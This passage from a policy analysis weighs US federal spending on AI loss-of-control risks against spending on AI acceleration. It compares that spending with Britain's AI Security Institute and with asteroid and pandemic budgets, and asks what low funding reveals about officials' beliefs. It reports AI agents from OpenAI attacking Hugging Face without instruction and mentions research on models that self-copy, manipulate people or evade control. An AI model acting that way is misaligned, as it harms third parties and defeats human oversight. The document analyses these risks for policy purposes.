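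**The share of requests granted** gives the most surprising result, because by this measure Congress has not clearly favored the largest AI building programs over the testing center. At its 2026 rate, the center has 37 percent of the $27 million that the administration requested for 2027. The Senate draft would give Genesis work at most 39 percent of the $1.2 billion requested for the Energy Department's new AI and quantum office. The same committee's defense bill has an additional $3 billion for the autonomous systems office, which requested $54.6 billion. By contrast, Congress gave the National Intelligence Program about 95 percent of its 2026 request, going by the figures in ExecutiveGov. The measure is easy to manipulate, because an agency that expects a cut can ask for more. The center's 37 percent is also a temporary rate under a stopgap, so Congress hasn't yet decided on it.

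**Legal force** depends on what happens when someone ignores a measure. Companies can ignore the center's findings and the White House Accord without legal penalty. The export restriction on Mythos and Fable was legally binding but had a different aim. The clearest binding order on control, NSPM-11, applies to national security agencies and not to a company's own experiments. On the spending side, a chip maker that qualifies for the 35 percent tax credit can claim it, but when the Energy Department announced its first Genesis awards, it could still cancel them. Legal force therefore varies as much within each side as between them, and it has no unit for calculating a ratio.

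These measures are useful for different questions, and averaging them into one score would only hide where their results differ. Staff numbers help in assessing testing capacity, and legal force in assessing whether the government could stop a dangerous project.

### A standard for fair comparisons

A comparison of federal spending on caution and acceleration should meet these conditions:

- Both sides use the same fiscal year, and the writer spreads multi-year money by a stated rule.
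- Both sides use the same budget stage, preferably obligations, with loans at their expected cost.
- The definitions are equally broad, and the writer says how much of the caution money concerns loss of control, or that nobody knows.
- Each amount appears once and can be traced to a named account or program.
- Spending that only partly serves AI appears as a range, and work that serves both aims appears separately.
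- The writer lists important unfunded rules beside the totals and states what secret or private spending could change.

No published federal figures meet all of these conditions. The closest usable comparison is the narrow one for fiscal 2026, which sets up to $10 million against at least $450 million, but the first figure is a ceiling and the second is planned awards.

Under every reasonable definition, the federal government puts much more money into building and buying AI than into caution of any kind. This holds even if all $1.8 billion of the core AI research requested for 2026 counts as caution, including the medical research and the work on faster models. Broad caution would then rise to $1.9 billion, and the low estimate for acceleration, with that research taken out, would fall to $5.5 billion, still almost three times as much. The order could reverse only if the government were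 secretly spending billions on caution, with no comparable secret spending on acceleration.

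## Spending on other catastrophic risks, in Britain, and in economic models

Federal spending on AI precautions is small next to federal spending on AI, and outside comparisons mostly suggest that it is also too small for the job. Britain gives its equivalent of the US testing center about eight times as much money, and the US government spends about 28 to 280 times the center's funding on asteroids, nuclear safety and pandemics. Economic models imply that far more spending is warranted, but the best-known one seems to contain a serious accounting error.

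### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its institute in 2023, at about the same time as the American one. DSIT (2025), then Britain's science and technology department, budgeted £66 million for it in the financial year 2025/26, which began in April 2025, and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30.

| | British institute | American center |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | £66 million ($89 million) in 2025/26, £60 million ($81 million) in 2026/27 | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million from a loan |
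| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | No published count; NIST expected 82 full-time equivalents in all its AI work |
| Testing | More than 30 models by mid-2026 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Loss of control | Named research areas | Not in its public duties; guidance in October 2026 |
| Power over companies | None | None |

The British staff and testing figures come from DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). The testing counts don't show which office does more, because one model can go through several evaluations.

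Press reports disagree about the size of the gap. Transformer put the British institute's funding at "almost six times" the center's in July 2026, while ABC News carried a November report that the center gets about an eighth of the British budget. Neither outlet gave its British figure, but DSIT's two figures explain both results. At about $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the sums are

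£66 million ≈ $89 million, and $89 million ÷ $15 million ≈ 5.9

£60 million ≈ $81 million, and $81 million ÷ $10 million ≈ 8.

Transformer counted half of the center's $10 million federal loan, and the November report evidently left it out. Without the loan, Britain's budget is eight times the American one, which is the better figure for what each government budgeted. The better figure for what each office could spend is five or six times, counting half the loan. The British economy is about an eighth the size of the American one, so Britain's budget is around 60 times as large as a share of the economy.

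This overstates the difference in national effort. The British institute pays for research that DARPA or the National Science Foundation might fund in the United States. The NSA and the Energy Department also run their own tests, and the United States can use British findings for free because the two offices have agreed to share research. But most of the leading developers are American, so one would expect the American office to be larger.

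### What Britain buys with the money

The two offices differ most in their mandates. The British institute kept its work on loss of control after it replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" in 2025, four months before the American one also dropped "Safety". Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, tied the change to economic growth, telling Parliament that none of the government's AI plans were possible without mitigating the risks (Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*).

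The AI Security Institute's website lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas. Its autonomy research includes whether models can copy themselves, manipulate people or otherwise evade control. Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in a written answer (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that the institute studies both the abilities a model would need to escape human control and its propensity to act against its operators' intentions. Of the two, Biden's 2024 orders covered only the abilities.

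The institute also helps run the Alignment Project, a group of funders distributing up to £27 million (about $36 million) for research on getting AI systems to follow human goals. That is more than the American center's full allowance for fiscal 2024 through 2026 combined, though not all of it is British government money. The AI Security Institute's *UK AISI's Alignment Team* describes the team's subject as autonomous systems that could cause egregious harm and are not under human control. It also says no known technical safeguard is reliable for AI beyond roughly human level. The institute's budget is not publicly broken down by risk, so its total spending on loss of control is as uncertain as the American center's.

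Britain's October 2026 budget widened the gap. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute an additional £120 million over an unstated number of years. If it covers three years, the institute would have about £100 million ($134 million) a year. The government also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). No known line in the American budget is as explicit about AI agents acting on their own.

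Professional Security reports that the same budget added £140 million to Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies. The new money for testing was nearly as large. A full British comparison would show a wider gap, because it would also include data centers, research and government purchases.

Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that a new government disbanded DSIT in July 2026 and moved the British institute to the center of government. One member of the House of Lords worried that such a reorganization would take 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI".

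### Asteroids, pandemics and nuclear reactors

The US government has long paid to guard against other disasters that are rare or have never happened. The table gives recent annual figures, and the asteroid figure is a budget request rather than an appropriation.

| Hazard | Federal money | Understanding of the hazard | Disaster before the program began | How funding grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | About $277 million requested for fiscal 2025 | Very good | No mass deaths in recorded history | From $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, then faster |
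| Pandemics | About $2.8 billion in fiscal 2024 for new drugs and vaccines and the national stockpile | Good, except for timing | Several, including the 1918 flu | In jumps after scares and outbreaks |
| Nuclear accidents | About $944 million in fiscal 2024, mostly from industry fees | Good | None at an American commercial plant | With the industry, from the 1950s |

**Asteroids** are the closest match to loss of control in one respect, because Congress paid for protection before any disaster. But they are much easier to deal with. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead. They have found more than 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer wide, and none of these is on course to hit Earth in the next century. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding them, but in 2009 it was still spending only about $4 million a year. The budget then grew faster, helped by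 plans to send astronauts to an asteroid and by an asteroid's explosion over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 that injured about 1,500 people. The later increases mostly paid for a spacecraft test and a new space telescope.

By that standard, $10 million in the center's first year was generous. But a 20-year delay that was tolerable for asteroids might not be for AI, because AI companies release more capable models every few months, while the number of dangerous asteroids doesn't rise.

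**Pandemic** spending suggests that even a disaster doesn't guarantee steady funding. Congress created a $5.6 billion fund for medical countermeasures in 2004, after the 2001 anthrax letters, and provided billions more when bird flu spread in 2005. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, but Congress did not provide the roughly $88 billion over five years that Biden requested in 2022 to prepare for the next pandemic. Much of the regular pandemic funding buys drugs and vaccines, so it is a poor comparison for the budget of an office that only tests AI systems.

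Nuclear safety had a substantial budget before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The atomic bomb had already shown what radiation could do, and no company could run a reactor without a license. One agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it, partly because the two roles conflicted. According to Transformer, some House members have discussed moving the AI testing center from the Commerce Department to another department for a similar reason, since Commerce's main job is to promote growth.

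The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a plant and employs inspectors at every site, so its budget indicates what a full licensing system costs. It recovers most of that budget from the companies it regulates. The annual fee for an operating reactor is more than $5 million, so the fees from two reactors would cover the center's allowance.

### Jones's model of optimal spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models a typical person who can either consume their income or give up part of it to reduce a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. The risk occurs at the end of a fixed period, ten years in the baseline. The person is selfish and places no value on future generations, and AI development goes ahead regardless.

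The best choice is to keep spending until the last dollar brings as much benefit in added safety as it would in consumption. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, this gives

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from spending one percent more. Jones takes the value of life as $10 million, about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right side is

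0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018,

so spending should be about 1.8 percent of income.

That is only a rough calculation, because effectiveness and risk both change as spending rises. In the full model, Jones assumes that money can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and that each full year of GDP spent on safety halves what remains of the removable half. Under these assumptions the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, or 1.58 years' worth of GDP in total. The remaining risk would be

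0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^1.58 = 0.67%.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Optimal spending per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% |

Optimal spending is lower when each dollar buys little safety, and also when money is so effective that a smaller sum removes most of the risk that can be removed. In Jones's formulas, it drops steeply from 7.2 percent to zero as the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate falls from 20 to about 15 percent.

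Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs and zero in a third. One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion, or roughly 1,700 times the broad estimate of $172 million a year for federal spending on caution of every kind.

### Problems with the model

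The baseline result in Jones's March 2025 draft fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8 percent of $56,000 a year for ten years costs each person about $88,000. It cuts the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life, so a selfish person would refuse to pay.

This seems to happen because the formula counts the safety gained from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If it counts all ten years of cost, the baseline answer falls to zero. With a starting risk of 5 percent, the lower of the two medians Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, the corrected formula gives about 8 percent of GDP a year. The simulations use the same formula, so their averages are probably too high as well. The corrected model can still justify very large spending, but only if the risk is well above 1 percent or spending is unusually effective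 at reducing it.

Nobody knows how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk. Jones's assumption is about the effect of spending a year of GDP, about $30 trillion. A $10 million office would spend far less, and its first few million dollars may reduce the risk much more per dollar, because researchers can start with the cheapest and most promising work. That money may also achieve nothing if developers ignore the results. Very large budgets would also be limited by how few people know how to do this research.

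Economists infer the value of life from choices about small risks, such as the extra pay workers want for slightly more dangerous jobs. That figure is also unreliable when applied to everyone's death, which would end families, institutions and future generations as well. Jones's selfish baseline leaves out most of that loss, so including it would raise the optimal spending.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects instead that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Such a system might have reasons to help them or leave them alone, in which case the starting risk is lower than the chance that developers lose control.

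Growiec and Prettner reach an even larger number in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). In their model, a planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid the danger, even at the low end of experts' risk estimates. The number is larger partly because they assume this sacrifice would bring complete safety, which no real program offers. They also assume that safe AI would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year, which makes survival far more valuable.

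Neither model gives a target for the federal budget, because companies could pay part of any optimal sum and a government could reduce the risk with rules that cost it little. Jones raises the idea of funding safety research with a tax on AI chips, and such a tax would resemble the fees reactor owners pay.

### What it takes to justify $10 million

A simpler calculation finds the smallest reduction in risk that would make a program worth its cost. It doesn't require an estimate of how effective the spending would be.

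Federal agencies use the value of a statistical life for this. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. There is no single federal value. The Transportation Department's was $13.7 million for 2024. At a round $13 million and a population of 340 million, the break-even cut in the chance of everyone's death is

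$10 million ÷ ($13 million × 340 million) ≈ 0.0000000023,

or about 2 in a billion. With the Transportation Department's value the answer is still about 2 in a billion, and with Jones's $10 million it is about 3. By the same method, the $277 million request for asteroid defense would need to cut the chance by about 1 in 16 million, if saving everyone's life were its only benefit.

The center's threshold is very low, but it doesn't show what probability officials assign to the disaster, because officials with very different estimates could approve the same $10 million. The cut in risk is the chance of disaster multiplied by the share of that chance the center removes. An official who puts the chance at 1 in 100 would need the center to remove less than a four-millionth of it, while one who puts it at 1 in a million would need the center to remove about 0.2 percent.

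The threshold is also only the minimum benefit needed to justify the spending. An official who expected a thousand times that benefit would approve the money too, though they ought to ask for more. An official who thought extinction impossible might still approve it for the center's work on cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Congress did not publish any such calculation when it set the amount.

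## Whether low spending shows disbelief in loss of control

Low spending on precautions is weak evidence that officials in Washington don't believe AI could escape human control. Congress allowed the testing center up to $10 million under both Biden, whose security adviser warned of catastrophe, and Trump, who dismisses an AI takeover as a hoax. Officials' statements are better evidence, although many are about how powerful AI will become rather than whether people will keep control of it.

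### The argument and its premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. The federal government spends little to prevent loss of control.
2. A government that took the risk seriously would spend much more.
3. So the federal government does not take the risk seriously.

A commenter on the web forum LessWrong made a similar but blunter argument under the title *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) The commenter argued that officials who accepted what AI companies say they are building would ban or nationalize the work, and that anyone who does less must not appreciate "the gravity of the situation". Max Stier, head of the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, drew a milder conclusion in September 2026. He said the signals from political leaders did not reflect an understanding of the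 crisis, according to Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul tehnologiei solicită reglementarea inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian version of an Associated Press story. Both were complaining about inaction in general. An argument based only on spending is weaker, because a government can act decisively without spending much.

The first premise is true of publicly disclosed spending. The center's records show no separate amount for loss of control, and the center could have spent at most about $30 million on all its work over three fiscal years. Secret programs and research under other names could raise the total.

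The argument's weak point is its second premise, that a worried government would spend more. If this were always true, the conclusion would follow. But a government can take a risk seriously and still spend little on it. NASA spent very little on finding dangerous asteroids for a decade after it adopted the goal, although nobody there doubted that asteroids hit the Earth. The weaker premise that a worried government would probably spend more makes the conclusion only somewhat more likely.

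The conclusion also assumes that the government holds a single view, which the fight over Trump's executive order on AI security contradicts. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report, recounts that David Sacks got Trump to scrap the May draft in a last-minute call. Chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then persuaded him to sign a slimmer version. The final order was a compromise between people who disagreed, so it doesn't show what the government as a whole believed.

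### How far low spending moves the odds

Suppose someone is undecided about whether the officials who set budgets believe AI may escape control. Suppose also that low spending is 70 percent likely if those officials believe it and 95 percent likely if they don't. Both numbers are invented. Seeing low spending then multiplies the odds of disbelief by

0.95 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.4.

The probability of disbelief rises from 50 percent to about 58 percent. Someone who started at 20 percent would end at about 25 percent. The table shows how the result changes if worried officials were less likely to spend so little.

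| Chance of low spending if officials believe | Chance if they don't | Factor | A 50% probability of disbelief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 1.4 | 58% |
| 40% | 95% | 2.4 | 70% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5 | 90% |

The first column matters most. Even if disbelieving officials were certain to spend little, the factor in the first row would still be about 1.4. The factor becomes large only when officials who believed in the risk would rarely spend so little. That would be so if experts had given Congress a costed plan, the money was available, nobody else was doing the work, and Congress voted the plan down. Nothing like this has happened. Representative Jay Obernolte withdrew his amendment to authorize $100 million a year for the center before his colleagues voted on it.

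Three years of low funding are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Congress made no new decision about the center in fiscal 2025, when it passed a full-year stopgap, and it repeated the 2024 amount in 2026. Applying the factor once for each year would give about 2.5, but that would treat the years as three separate decisions.

Other budget evidence points the other way. The administration asked for $27 million for the center in fiscal 2027 while trying to cut most of NIST's other work. If officials who believed in loss of control had a 40 percent chance of making such a request, and officials who didn't had a 30 percent chance, the request would multiply the odds of disbelief by 0.75. Together with the low spending, that gives

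1.36 × 0.75 ≈ 1.02,

so the two would almost cancel out.

### Congress, the calendar and hiring

A government worried about loss of control may still spend little for other reasons. One possible reason is that Congress and the President want different sums. For fiscal 2026, Trump proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*, and the National Science Foundation by 57 percent. Congress rejected both cuts, but it did reduce the science foundation's funding by nearly 4 percent, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* puts the remaining funding at $8.8 billion.

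The final figures therefore don't show exactly what either side wanted. But they do show that Congress will overrule a president by billions of dollars when it cares enough. If most members had wanted $100 million for the center, Trump's budget request would not have stopped them. The split between the branches makes it hard to say who chose $10 million, but it does little to explain why the sum was so small.

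The 2026 funding package limits what a worried official can do alone. According to MeriTalk, it bars agencies from redirecting money to create a program without approval from Congress. A Commerce secretary who became alarmed in August about AI agents escaping could reassign some staff, but would need that approval to start a new program with money from an old one.

Budgets also lag events. The House Appropriations Committee formally reported its fiscal 2027 bill for NIST on 15 May, and the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill for the center in late June, as Roll Call reported. OpenAI disclosed only on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so neither bill could have been a response. The Senate Appropriations Committee printed its draft on 12 November, but the title page is dated June, so much of the text may be older than the attack.

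The government can move faster than the regular budget process when it wants to. The White House sent Congress an $87.6 billion emergency request in June 2026. Trump signed a stopgap funding law on 2 September, six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Congress can write exceptions into such a law for programs that need more money at once, but there is no sign that it did so for the center, which ABC News still put at $10 million a year in November. The slow budget process explains why the center had no full-year increase by then, but not why it didn't get a small emergency increase.

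Science adviser Michael Kratsios gave a different reason at the July hearing, saying that experts are hard to hire. NIST's accounts partly support this, since its AI program committed only about three quarters of its fiscal 2025 appropriation that year. But Britain has hired more than 100 technical staff for its institute. A shortage of experts is also a reason to offer higher pay, which requires a larger budget. Hiring problems would keep the center from using a billion dollars well, but probably not $30 million.

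### Companies, rules and donors

Some officials may spend little because they expect AI companies to prevent loss of control. Sacks, by then co-chair of a White House technology council, told a Politico event in September: "It is the responsibility of these companies to maintain control of their products." According to Hindustan Times, he thought existing product liability and fraud laws were largely sufficient for now. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* reports that at the end of that month Vice President JD Vance also favored liability and competition over "a massive new regulatory regime".

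An official could think the danger serious and still spend little on it, believing that developers are best placed to prevent it. Developers have the models, the engineers and most of the money. But liability works badly for the worst cases. If an escaped agent caused $5 trillion of damage, a developer worth $1 trillion could pay for at most a fifth of it, and a court order would not stop an agent that nobody could find. Relying on lawsuits makes more sense for someone who expects failures to be limited and repairable, so it is some evidence that officials do not believe in at least the extreme forms of loss of control.

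Officials might also prefer rules to grants. That explanation fits the Biden administration fairly well, since it required companies to report on models that could evade human control while giving the center very little money. It fits Trump less well. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief scientist of Google's parent company, proposed an industry-funded body to set AI standards, modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. It would have cost the Treasury almost nothing, so a president who disliked grants but wanted strong rules had a good reason to accept. According to Hindustan Times, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk told Trump their objections, and he did not agree to the proposal. But the objections were partly about who would run the body and whether it would favor OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so his refusal doesn't show that he thought the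 risk was imaginary.

Another explanation, raised by critics in both parties, is that Trump is too close to technology companies. The Straits Times' *Trump’s tech ties come under bipartisan fire after AI agents go rogue* reports that these companies and their executives gave more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with him. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, called the relationship between companies and government staff "too cozy". Democratic senator Ron Wyden thought Trump had been absent because he sees AI company owners as allies. If these critics are right, officials could privately fear loss of control and still do little about it.

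But the donors don't all want the same thing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave MAGA Inc. $25 million in 2025, while OpenAI asked policymakers to give the testing center more money and support, as ABC News reported. Donations may get an executive a hearing with the President, but they don't explain why those who wanted less oversight won.

### The race with China and the missing plan

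Some officials see building AI quickly as a form of protection. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that the administration treats American technological primacy as a matter of national security so that it can oppose slowing down as dangerous. This is a critic's reading, but Trump's own words support it. In September he wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That month, around the time he agreed on an incident channel with China, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

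A lead in AI can help with loss of control if the leader uses the extra time for precautions. A company six months ahead of its rivals could test a model for two months and still release it first. Trump has resisted calls to use the American lead this way. A lead also doesn't protect anyone from American systems, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which came from one of the country's leading developers. The race explains high spending on acceleration better than it explains low spending on caution, because the government could give the center $100 million, a fiftieth of the sum announced for the Genesis Mission, without delaying any data centers.

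Another problem is that nobody is sure what to fund. Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to Biden, discussed this with New York Times columnist Ezra Klein in March 2025. In an excerpt on the LessWrong page for *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, Buchanan said the Biden team had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after it left office. Klein was frustrated that people describe an enormous change two or three years away but struggle to say what anyone should do about it. Technology journalist Timothy B. Lee made the same complaint in the title of his response in Understanding AI, *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*.

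Obernolte's reason for withdrawing his amendment, that nobody could yet know what the center needed, is good evidence for this explanation. But uncertainty about which methods work is a reason to pay for research to find out. After one workshop, DARPA listed 15 research challenges, several of them about agents that misbehave, and a government could fund all 15 without knowing which would succeed.

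These explanations do much more to explain why the government hasn't spent billions than why it hasn't spent $100 million. A government that believed in loss of control might well lack the staff, plan and time to spend billions on it. It would have fewer excuses for giving its own testing center only about a tenth of what a Republican sponsor thinks the center needs. The strength of the argument from low spending therefore depends on what "much more" means in the second premise.

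### Belief in powerful AI and belief in escape

Officials who call AI the most important technology in history do not necessarily fear losing control of it, though people often assume they do. A general might expect AI agents to win wars and also expect every one of them to obey. An engineer who thinks today's agents are mediocre might still worry that one will delete the wrong files and hide it. Heavy spending on data centers and military AI is good evidence that officials expect AI to be powerful, but officials with either view about control could spend this way.

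Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, illustrates the ambiguity. When a reporter asked him on 13 January 2025 to name the greatest threat to national security, he chose the speed at which AI would transform the world over China and Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). A few days later he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that the next few years would determine whether AI leads to catastrophe, and whether China or America prevails. He was also troubled that private companies, rather than the government, were developing AI.

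Sullivan's published words about catastrophe sound like fear of loss of control, but a commentary from the Atlantic Council took the catastrophe to be losing the contest with China, and his words allow both readings. Buchanan's words are similarly ambiguous. He expected transformative AI before the end of the decade and spoke of the next team's duty to national security and prosperity. This shows that he believed AI would be powerful, but not whether he thought it might escape human control.

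At the July congressional hearing, Obernolte called the OpenAI incident a "loss of control." In the reported exchange, Kratsios did not say whether he thought AI might escape.

Vance has spoken about the subject more often than most, and his position has been fairly steady. In April 2026 he called the heads of the leading AI companies after a White House briefing on Anthropic's Mythos, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. He was alarmed about hacking. In September he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life and was much more worried about a slow loss of privacy, according to Arvinte (2026), in *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”*. That week he also advised companies that think they are building Frankenstein to stop. Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te”*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, interpreted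 this as a willingness to consider that the risk might be real.

Two weeks later, Vance said a takeover like Skynet's, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films, was "just not gonna happen". He did think developers might carelessly build tools that hurt people. His main fear in a speech in Alabama, which the Russian news site CNews reported on 2 December, was that AI could create extreme inequality and turn Americans into "wage slaves". So he rejects the idea of machines seizing power, even though he expects AI to be very powerful.

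Sacks has been more dismissive. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News on 14 September (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Two days later, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported his suggestion that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI could kill everyone. Yet by telling companies to "maintain control of their products", Sacks accepted that developers have to work at keeping control. He invests in AI companies, so he has a financial reason to play down the danger, in addition to any honest doubts.

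Other members of Congress take the opposite view, though no member can appropriate money alone. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited scientists' concern about AI "becoming independent of human control", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

The table sets these statements beside each person's public position on money for the testing center.

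| Official | Powerful AI | AI escaping control | Money for the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and Buchanan, early 2025 | Expected | Unclear | Biden requested a share of $50.0 million for fiscal 2025 |
| Obernolte, July 2026 | Expected | Named it after the OpenAI attack | Closer to $100 million a year |
| Kratsios, July 2026 | Expected | No clear statement | More than it has |
| Trump, September 2026 | Expected | Dismissed a takeover | His administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027 |
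| Sacks, September 2026 | Unclear | Called the fears a panic | None known |
| Vance, September 2026 | Expected | Dismissed a takeover but not careless products | None known |
| Ansari and Sanders, November 2026 | Expected | Feared it | None known; Ansari wanted a pause |

The best evidence against inferring beliefs from the center's budget comes from comparing two presidents. Biden's order on AI named "the evasion of human control", while Trump dismisses that risk. If spending followed belief, Trump should have requested less for the center than Biden did. Their requests probably differed little, and it is unclear which was larger because nobody knows how much of Biden's $50.0 million was for the center. Congress settled on the same amount under both presidents.

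Public statements are also imperfect evidence of belief. Sullivan was leaving office and would not have to fund anything he recommended. Vance may have wanted to calm voters, and Obernolte was promoting his own bill. Statements are stronger evidence when the speaker risks something by making them, as when an aide argues against the President's known position. By that standard, the most informative evidence comes from inside Trump's White House, though only through anonymous accounts.

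### What changed after the July attack

OpenAI's disclosure gave any official who had thought agents would never attack anyone without instructions a concrete reason to reconsider. As far as is known, people could still stop the agents, so the incident was a warning rather than loss of control in the strict sense. If officials took the warning seriously, one would expect some change in their statements, requirements or spending.

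Officials' words changed more in private than in public. Mythos had already alarmed them in the spring, when one called it a "red flashing light", but they feared then that people would use AI to break into banks and utilities. The July attack added fears of out-of-control models, Hindustan Times reports. Wiles, Bessent and others had been meeting almost daily about AI risks, though much of their attention still went to misuse by rogue developers and foreign states. In public, the administration was still only watching events two weeks after the disclosure, though Trump mentioned he was considering controls, according to The Straits Times.

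But on 14 September Trump told an audience that "the robots will not be taking over". That week he also wrote that stories of AI destroying humanity were a hoax, according to Digi24. People familiar with the discussions told the Journal that his aides had had little success convincing him that AI has significant downsides. His statements are direct evidence that he does not believe AI will take over, and much stronger evidence than anything in the budget. It is less clear that he denies smaller failures, because two weeks later he signed the White House Accord, in which companies promised to keep their models from hacking systems in unintended ways.

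Rules and procedures changed more. The federal holds on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 came before the disclosure and mainly concerned misuse and foreign access. The measures that followed dealt more directly with agents acting on their own. They included the Accord, the demand that developers disclose incidents, the October guidance on agents that evade their controls, and the incident channel with China. None of them cost much, and most relied on companies to cooperate. ABC News reported that Trump also asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on risks. If that is the council Sacks co-chairs, he would help oversee the report, and he has already called the fears a panic.

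The center's funding did not visibly change. Kovac reported that on 22 July, the day after the disclosure, the administration announced more than $5 billion for AI in science while Kratsios faced lawmakers' questions. The timing looks bad, but agencies must have prepared most of that announcement before they knew about the attack.

The change in procedures is stronger evidence that officials believed loss of control was a real danger than the unchanged budget is that they didn't. Within three months of seeing a kind of behavior that the earlier holds had hardly addressed, officials singled it out. But they may have been responding to public anxiety before the November elections. A politician who thought the danger was nonsense could still sign a voluntary pledge to reassure voters. The private meetings are harder to explain that way, since voters didn't know about them at the time.

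The unchanged budget, by contrast, shows very little so far. Suppose that officials who believed in loss of control had only a 15 percent chance of getting the center more money by 4 December, because of the budget calendar, and that officials who didn't had a 3 percent chance. The lack of an increase then multiplies the odds of disbelief by

0.97 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.1.

The full-year law for fiscal 2027 will be a better test, because Congress will be deciding after the attack and in response to a request for $27 million. If officials who believe in the risk of loss of control would leave the center at $10 million 40 percent of the time, and those who don't would do so 85 percent of the time, a third allowance of $10 million would multiply the odds of disbelief by about 2.1. Another stopgap would provide almost no evidence either way. Granting the full $27 million would not necessarily show belief,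 because the money may be for tests of Chinese models and cyberattacks, unless the law or its explanatory statement assigns part of it to keeping AI agents under control.
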